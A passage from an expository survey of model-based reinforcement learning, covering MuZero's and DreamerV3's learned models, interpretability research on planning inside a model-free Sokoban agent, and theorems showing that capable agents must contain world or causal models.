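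This loss has no term for reconstructing the screen, so the model can ignore details such as a decorative background. The loss also does not compare the hidden state that g predicts with the one that h computes from the next real observation, although Holland's equation for a valid model requires the two to agree. MuZero's hidden states can therefore diverge from the real sequence of events as long as the predicted rewards, values and policies stay right.

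MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat R2D2, the best earlier model-free program, in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero's learned model still performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect one when searches ran about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

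### How accurate MuZero's model is

A model is value-equivalent if it gives the same results as the real environment when an agent uses it to calculate r + γV(s′), the target of a temporal-difference update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a model can be correct about value even if it is wrong about observations. Value equivalence is always relative to a particular set of policies and value functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, with some approximations and a modest smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a measure of how far its model is from value equivalence. But this result covers only the policy that collected the data, while search is meant to find a better policy.

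He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested when MuZero's learned model is accurate. They trained 30 agents on each of two small control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For sequences of actions that an agent often took, its model predicted the total reward well over a few steps, but the error grew with the number of steps. They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the same agent's later, better policies.

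To see what this meant for planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model. They then ran the search without the policy output to guide it. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy output restored, searching the model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

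He and colleagues suggest that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by revealing new plans. This is speculation, and experiments in three small environments cannot establish whether it is true for Go. But the experiments show that an agent can perform well with a model that is reliable only near the agent's usual behaviour.

### How DreamerV3 represents its environment

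DreamerV3 must predict both what the agent will observe and the reward it will receive. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3's three networks, which learn together while the agent plays. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates values, and the actor is the policy that chooses actions.

At each step, the world model computes a memory m from the previous memory, encoding and action. An encoder then combines m with the new observation x to produce a compact encoding e, made up of discrete codes. A separate predictor estimates e from m alone, and this estimate replaces the encoder's output during imagination, when there is no new observation. The encoder and predictor output probabilities, q and p respectively, and the program samples the encoding from these so that the model can represent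 several possible outcomes.

Training reduces L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep, where

L_pred = −log p(x | m, e) − log p(r | m, e) − log p(c | m, e)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[q* ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ p*]).

The prediction loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the real observation x, the real reward r and the real value of c, which records whether the episode continued. KL measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the encoder's, and the asterisk marks whichever of the two training holds fixed. The dynamics loss therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder, while the representation loss trains the encoder to produce encodings that are easier to predict.

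The floor of 1 helps to prevent the encoder from giving every observation the same encoding, which would make guessing trivial. If the encoder is certain of a single code and the predictor gives that code a probability of one quarter, KL is ln 4, or 1.39, which is above the floor, so both losses stay active. At a probability of one half, KL is 0.69, which is below it, so both losses switch off and training concentrates on the prediction loss.

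### One imagined sequence

To practise, DreamerV3 starts from a stored moment of real play. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and the reward, and the two continue in this way up to a horizon of 16 steps. The program then works backwards to calculate a return for each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the formula as

R(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)v(t+1) + λR(t+1)],

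where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets how much weight later imagined steps receive. At the end of the sequence, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would follow.

This example from the video game Minecraft uses γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. Hafner and colleagues use 0.997 and 0.95.

| Imagined step | Predicted reward | Critic's estimate | Calculated return | Difference |
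|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk up to iron ore | 0 | 1.80 | 2.16 | +0.36 |
| 2. Mine the ore | 1 | 2.00 | 2.80 | +0.80 |
| 3. Sequence ends | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |

At step 2 the return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and at step 1 it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 2.16. Both returns exceed the critic's estimates, so training makes both actions more likely and raises the estimates. The actor also receives a small bonus for varying its choices.

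Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so an imagined sequence of 16 steps covers less than a second of play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is far too long for one imagined sequence to cover. The critic therefore has to link many short sequences by spreading value backwards from rewarding states, as in Sutton's maze.

### One set of settings for over 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on over 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning programs usually need adjusting for each kind of task, partly because rewards differ in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. It also scales down large returns before training the actor.

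DreamerV3 used the same learning settings throughout, though Hafner and colleagues chose the amount of training per step of experience to suit each set of tasks. It matched or beat specialised programs in most comparisons, but EfficientZero kept the record on a test that allows only two hours of Atari play.

DreamerV3's designers also tested which training signals mattered. They ran two tests on 14 tasks. In one, they kept the world model's internal representation from learning by reconstructing observations, and in the other, from learning by predicting rewards and values. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which MuZero's designers chose not to require. This result is better evidence that the model is useful than the paper's sample videos, in which DreamerV3 predicts the next 45 frames of a scene from five real images and a list of actions.

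### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft requires gathering wood, making tools, mining stone and iron, and digging deep underground. Dreamer started each episode in a new random world and received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way, from a log to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues ran the training ten times, for 100 million steps each, and every run found at least one diamond. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. None of the three other algorithms they trained found a diamond.

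*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes at the end of training. The researchers also made the task easier by letting the agent break blocks faster than a normal player and craft an item with a single action.

DreamerV3's developers say it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a curriculum. But the 12 rewards marked out the sequence of tools, so the program hardly discovered that sequence itself. It did have to find out how to obtain each item in an unfamiliar landscape. On the project's web page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues show successful runs in which the program swims across lakes and crosses mountains. Nobody wrote these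 behaviours into the program, though they would be obvious to any Minecraft player.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

DreamerV3 learned from its own mistakes, which may be too risky for a real robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside the world model.

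| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Controls | Simplified crafting and faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Guidance | Rewards for 12 items | Recorded play and a fixed sequence of tasks |
| Length of a test episode | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The two success rates are not directly comparable because the conditions differ so much. Dreamer 4's rate is based on only about seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes. Its result for the iron pickaxe, an earlier item, is more reliable. Dreamer 4 made one in 29 per cent of episodes, compared with 11 per cent for an imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text.

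Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model they tested. The model kept only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

In another experiment, the model saw video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but received the players' actions for only one of them. In the other two, it was still 76 to 80 per cent as accurate as a model that had received every action, depending on the measure. Some of what it learned about the effects of actions evidently did not depend on the scenery. The paper also includes convincing examples of video predictions for a robot, but they do not show that a robot could learn a task this way.

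*NashDreamer* (2026) adapts the Dreamer design to competitive games with hidden information. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a memory method to DreamerV3 and two related systems.

### What the designers left to training

MuZero and Dreamer have internal models because their designers built them in, not because the agents discovered them. The designers also chose what each model must predict, but not what the numbers in a hidden state or an encoding would represent. DreamerV3's training requires these numbers to preserve much of what the agent observes, whereas MuZero's places almost no constraint on what they represent.

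The designers also did not write the strategies that the agents develop with their models. But Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of players, which already contained many of these strategies. It reached items more often and sooner after practising in its model than when it only imitated the players. This shows that practice improved the recorded strategies, but not that Dreamer 4 invented new ones.

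### Policies that exploit errors in the model

A policy that practises in a model learns to do what the model rates highly, whether or not the rating is right. Suppose twenty actions are all worth 1. The model rates nineteen of them correctly but has little data on the twentieth and rates it at 3, so training pushes the policy towards that action. If the model had rated it at −1, the policy would have avoided it and lost nothing. Errors do not cancel out, because training favours actions the model overrates. The evolved landing programs exploited a faulty simulator in much the same way, but a learned simulator is likely to have many more faults, especially in situations missing from its data.

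Errors also accumulate over a sequence. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that the imagined data follow the current policy, so the policy's actions determine where errors build up.

One remedy is to collect new experience as the policy changes. If DreamerV3 tries the overrated action in the real game, it earns 1, and the model can learn from this lower-than-predicted reward. But it may never correct its estimate of an action it underrates, just as most of Sutton's agents never found the short cut. World-VLA-Loop, a system for training robot policies, also feeds the updated policy's attempts back into its model. Results from He and colleagues support the reasoning behind this remedy, since MuZero's models were most accurate for the policy from the same stage of training.

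An agent that learns only from recordings cannot check its model in this way, but its designers can keep its policy close to the behaviour the model was trained on. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for differing from a frozen copy that imitates the players. MuZero's policy output has a similar effect, because it steers the search towards familiar actions. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model made smaller errors on action sequences searched with the policy's guidance than on those searched freely. The drawback is that the agent may miss a good strategy that nobody has tried.

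Designers can also make the model itself less prone to error. Dreamer 4 adds slight noise to the earlier frames it predicts from, so that small flaws in its own output affect later predictions less. Hafner and colleagues also changed the training loss to measure errors in the predicted frame itself, because their previous method let subtle errors build up over long videos. This change alone cut a standard measure of error in video quality from 326 to 151. They did not measure in that test whether the policy exploited the model less.

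Two further precautions keep the model from predicting success too often. Half of the training sequences show players succeeding at a task, and a model trained on these could predict success whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore train its predictions only on the other half, which they sample evenly from all the recordings. They also hide the current task from the part of the model that predicts the video, because it might otherwise learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one.

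Dreamer 4 did better in the real game after practising in its model, so the benefit of practice outweighed any harm from model errors it exploited. All these precautions were used together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

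## Planning inside a Sokoban agent trained without a model

DeepMind researchers trained an agent called DRC on the puzzle game Sokoban. It has no built-in model like those of MuZero and Dreamer, and no component for searching through possible moves. Researchers later found plans in the internal activity of agents of this kind, but they disagree about whether the agents search among those plans.

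### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves one square at a time around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Most of this research uses a version with four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level becomes unsolvable.

The player can also go wrong by pushing a box onto a target where it blocks the only way to another box. The agent receives a reward of 1 for getting a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, receives 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step. The blocking move earns an immediate reward, but the problem it causes appears only many moves later. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot rely on memorised solutions.

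### An agent with no built-in search

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network trained with a model-free method. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. In the versions researchers later examined, the memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square. Each update computes a square's new numbers mainly from its own old ones and those of its eight neighbours, and a summary of the whole board helps distant squares affect one another. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move.

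Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data and do better when it has more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of unseen levels from the easiest set. An agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84 per cent, and a network whose structure imitates a standard planning method solved 56 per cent. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

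Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

A large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers examined the network itself.

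### Reading a plan from the agent's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels from the easiest set. For every square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers to both questions are up, down, left, right and never.

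The researchers recorded the agent on 3,000 levels, labelled each square with what later happened there, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's memory. The smallest probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. A larger one also received those for the eight surrounding squares. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself.

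They scored each of the five answers by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and then averaged the scores. On most squares, the agent will never push a box again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right, but its average F1 would be only about 0.2. The averages in the table are calculated from the scores for the separate answers.

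| What the probe predicts | Board only | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's approach, from one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's approach, from nine squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push, from one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push, from nine squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because an empty square looks the same whether or not a box will cross it. The nine-square baseline is a better comparison, but its scores are still far below those from the agent's memory. The numbers stored for a single square evidently reflect boxes, walls and targets elsewhere on the board.

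Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of future actions. Probes given a layer's entire memory predicted the next ten actions only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan is more like a map with arrows that show where each box will go but not the order of the moves.

### How the plan grows

When the researchers drew the decoded arrows tick by tick, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. They call this parallel bidirectional search. The simplified example below shows a board surrounded by walls, with one box at B2 and one target at D5. The number after each arrow is the round in which the arrow appears.

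| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | | | |
| **B** | | box, → 1 | → 2 | → 3 | ↓ 2 | |
| **C** | | | wall | wall | ↓ 1 | |
| **D** | | | wall | | target | |

In round 1, one arrow appears at the box and another on the square above the target. In round 2, the route from the box grows one square to the right and the route from the target grows one square up. They meet at B4 in round 3. The complete route has five arrows, so growing it from one end would have taken five rounds. With four boxes and four targets, all eight ends can grow in the same round, because the network updates every square at once.

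The decoded plans also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor where it would have blocked access to another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route. In other levels, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they show.

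Bush and colleagues drew these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so they do not show how often the agent revises a bad plan. A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor and a second target at its entrance. The agent started next to another box, which it could push straight onto the second target, sealing the corridor. If a plan grows backward from the far end, a longer corridor should require more computation before the plan reaches the entrance. As expected, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long.

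### Changing the plan

To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its memory with the help of the probes. If g is the set of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's set of weights for a particular answer, the edit is

g′ = g + w,

which makes the memory look more like that answer to the probe.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" weights to squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

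| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in five of the six cases, though their success varied greatly between sets of random weights. Disturbing the memory along the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent go the other way. The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where the random edits almost never worked.

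Another experiment is harder to explain as disturbance, because the edits made the agent play better. Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 corridor-type levels. The researchers added an arrow at the corridor's entrance, as if the plan had grown back that far, or an arrow that moved the nearby box out of the way. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it had otherwise failed. The result depended on the layer. In layer 2, the arrow for the agent's path was highly effective, while the arrow for the box did no better than random weights.

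Plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues trained new probes every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. Most of the rise in probe scores came in this period, when the agent also began to solve more levels if it was held still for five steps at the start. Many abilities improve together early in training, so without the edits this timing would be weak evidence that the two are connected.

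### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC agent at the same time. Their probe for box movements could predict at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward.

The researchers concluded that the loops give the network time to work on its plan before the agent makes a move it cannot undo. Most of the 13,702 loops they recorded began in the first five steps of a level. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least the next 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of levels. Plans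 were worse than usual at the start of a loop and improved faster during it.

In this version of the game, the agent had no action for standing still. When Taufeeque and colleagues added one and gave it a smaller penalty than moving, newly trained agents used it in place of many of the steps spent pacing in loops. Pacing is a sensible strategy for an agent that can compute only while the game is running, but nobody had programmed it, and the researchers call it surprising.

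Their edits were more exact than those of Bush and colleagues. If h is the memory and p the probe's weights, the probe's score is h · p, and the edit is

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) p / ‖p‖².

The edit changes the memory just enough to raise the score to a chosen level α. If the score is 4 and α is 30, the edit adds 26. Adding a fixed amount instead might be too weak in one position and strong enough to disrupt the network in another.

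On hard levels from the standard collection, edits to the box plan changed the next move as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any that worked without obviously trapping a box. Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent of cases on the same two measures. Bush and colleagues had instead found the agent's path easier to change than the box's route.

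Differences between the tests probably account for much of this. Bush and colleagues edited whole stretches of the short path, and their success rate for the agent's path fell sharply when they left those edits out. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent or box was, often while the agent was pushing a box. Their later work suggests that the agent's stored path affects its moves only when it is not pushing a box.

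### From arrows to individual weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a DRC network builds its plan. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so there are 96 channels. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 20 that mark where a box will move in a particular direction and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions. The researchers could not interpret 21.

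These labels let anyone read the plan from the network without training a probe. The researchers tested the labels by repeatedly erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps, while letting it respond to the current board. Erasing the stored information in the 59 channels that carry routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5 per cent. Erasing it in a random 37 of the route channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

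Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than edits based on the earlier probe. For the agent's own path, the rate rose from 20.7 per cent with the probe to 53.2 per cent with channel edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The weights connecting these channels form small grids called kernels, which determine how each square affects its neighbours. On the example board, a forward kernel copies the "right" arrow from B2 to B3 and then to B4. A backward kernel copies the "down" arrow from C5 up to B5. Other kernels let a route turn, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

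Suppose a second route also starts down from the box, through C2 to D2, and turns right. The wall at D3 blocks it and produces a negative value. The kernel that normally extends routes backward carries this negative value from D2 to C2 and then to B2, which erases the route. The network can therefore use the same weights to build good routes and to abandon bad ones.

When two good routes start from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the box's square, and a slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two such routes, both stayed active. The network also has separate channels for moves further in the future, so it can store one box's route across a square while another box still has to cross that square in a different direction.

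This explanation is detailed enough that researchers can test it by using it to change what the agent can do. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. On larger boards its routes tended to fade, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

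### Whether this counts as search

The three studies agree that DRC stores a plan, that the plan improves with more computation, and that it influences what the agent does. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three, so they are not fully independent.

Bush and colleagues think the agent searches, because it replaces planned routes that would fail, but Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not. They defined search as producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They saw the agent's plans change but found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan failed. How much extra time helped the agent on a level was also unrelated to how much work a standard search program needed to solve it.

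The 2025 study supplied much of the missing evidence by finding two routes active at once and a mechanism that chooses between them. It remains unclear whether the mechanism compares outcomes. A route's strength works somewhat like a value, because targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it, but it does not record the route's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. The routes compete as they grow, which produces much the same choices as comparing their values would.

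Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That description is reasonable if choosing among routes in this way counts as reasoning towards a goal, but the experiments establish the mechanism either way.

### A plan and a model of the environment

The arrows in DRC's memory predict what will happen if the agent behaves as usual. A model in the strict sense also predicts the results of actions the agent would not choose. The probes cannot test whether DRC makes such predictions, because their labels come from what the agent later did.

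The kernels are better evidence. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right and that a wall stops it, and they apply these rules on any square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned transition model. This model covers only how boxes and the agent move in one game, but nobody trained the network to predict those movements.

The network's design made planning easier to learn. Its memory has a place for every square, and its updates connect neighbouring squares, just as moves in Sokoban do. This structure provides much of what a route planner needs, but it isn't sufficient, because the network built to imitate a planning method also suited grids and did much worse.

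Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study also report signs of planning in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, a common type of image-processing network that lacks DRC's memory. Bush and colleagues add preliminary results from a DRC agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, and they cite work by Erik Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment less suited to its design.

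## Proofs that capable agents contain a model of their environment

Taufeeque and colleagues found part of a transition model in DRC by studying the weights of individual networks. A mathematical proof could cover every agent with a given level of ability, no matter how its designers built or trained it.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to a system to keep some outcome steady. According to their theorem, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as it can be is isomorphic to the system, meaning that their structures match.

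The proof supports a weaker claim. It measures success by how predictable the regulator makes the outcome. If a regulator does as well as possible and contains no unnecessary randomness, its response R depends only on the state S of the system:

R = h(S).

Conant and Ashby treat the function h as the model. Unlike Holland's homomorphisms, h does not have to predict anything, and it can even be constant. For example, a lamp that is always on keeps a windowless corridor lit whatever the weather, and its output is a function of the weather only in the sense that a constant function is one.

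Wentworth (2021) raises a related objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. An optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but the theorem does not show that anything inside the regulator works out the state. Wentworth repairs the theorem by making the regulator store information before it learns which of many goals it must pursue. Because the regulator does not yet have its goal, it cannot store just a response and has to keep its information about the system.

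### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also make it their central assumption that the agent can handle a wide range of goals. They define a world model as an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of s, a and s′. This definition is strict because it includes actions the agent may never choose.

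The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states must not change over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal along with its observations and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step", or a set of alternative sequences, any of which counts as success. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent may fall short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ of that rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

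Suppose the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or comes closer to the best possible performance.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

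Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. A researcher does not know this figure and can only set the robot goals and watch its first action. The researcher sets it the goal of pushing the door 100 times, returning to the door after each push. If the robot's first action is to turn left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

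Once the robot has turned, it cannot affect the count, so the only decision that matters is which way to turn. The table gives the probability of success for each choice.

| k | Left: at most k openings | Right: more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.1% | 97.9% | right |
| 65 | 16.3% | 83.7% | right |
| 69 | 45.1% | 54.9% | right |
| 70 | 53.8% | 46.2% | left |
| 75 | 88.6% | 11.4% | left |

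The researcher raises k from 0 and notes the value at which the robot switches. The best possible robot switches at 70. The researcher then subtracts a half, because the switch falls between two whole numbers, and divides by the number of tries to get an estimate of 0.695.

A less capable robot may switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.1, it still has to switch at exactly 70, because the worse choice at 69 or 70 would reduce its success rate by more than a tenth of the best rate. With δ = 0.5, it can switch anywhere from 68 to 72, so the estimate is within 0.03 of the true value. The theorem guarantees only an error below 0.065 in that case, because its bound must hold for every possible probability and number of tries.

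A goal with a hundred tries has depth 201, because each try adds two subgoals and the first turn adds one. The researcher can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, without looking inside the robot.

A researcher can recover a good model even from a poor agent, if the agent can handle long enough goals. To guarantee an error below 0.05 for the door, the researcher needs about 84 tries if the robot is optimal, and about 840 if it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. The guarantee is less informative for rare events. If a push jams the door once in a thousand times, the guaranteed error after 100 tries is about three times the probability itself, so the robot could have no model of jamming and still meet the standard.

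### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If it pushes the door rather than kicking it, the chances of success for pushing and kicking might be 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.8. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices put no limits on them.

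This exception fits Holland's bacterium, whose tacit model prescribes an action without comparing alternatives. It also means that good performance proves an agent has a model only if the goals are long enough for differences in probability to affect the best choice.

### An experiment with agents that break the rules

Because no realistic agent is reliable at every goal of a given depth, Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for such agents. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random probabilities and at most five possible results for each action in each state. They trained ten agents for each of several amounts of random experience, then used a simplified procedure that compares runs of successes with runs of failures. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

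| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The recovered model was fairly accurate for agents with enough experience, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions. The error hardly fell beyond a depth of 100, presumably because the recovered model was already about as accurate as what the agent had learned.

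However, these agents had internal models by design. Each one estimated the probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The procedure had no access to those estimates. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an imperfect planner, but it does not test whether a model-free learner would acquire one.

### Robustness and causal models

An agent may also have to pursue the same goal while its environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned a causal model, one that records which variables influence which.

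Suppose a program diagnoses infections partly from fever. It can use the correlation between the two in hospital records without knowing which causes the other. But if a ward starts giving every patient a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature no longer suggests that a patient is healthy. A program that knows infection causes fever can adjust for the drug, though the original records alone may not show the direction of causation.

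The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the relevant parts of its environment. The agent knows how the environment has changed, and the possible changes include every way of altering one variable without regard to the others, as well as random mixtures of such changes. If the agent decides optimally under all of them, its decisions determine the causal model of all the variables that influence its score. This holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on the average score. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

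This proof also relies on finding where the agent switches decisions. Suppose a treatment does 3 units of good on average after one change and 1 unit of harm after another. If the first change occurs with probability q and the second otherwise, the expected benefit is 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1. A competent agent will therefore start treating patients when q passes one quarter, and a switch at that point reveals that the ratio of benefit to harm is 3 to 1. Comparing many mixtures of changes in this way gives the whole causal model.

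Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging one. If two variables always change together in a fixed environment, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. The causal theorem applies only to decisions that don't change the environment, which excludes nearly every agent described so far. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. Yamin, Deka and colleagues write in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Ceriscioli and Mohan did so for sequential decisions in 2025.

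### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

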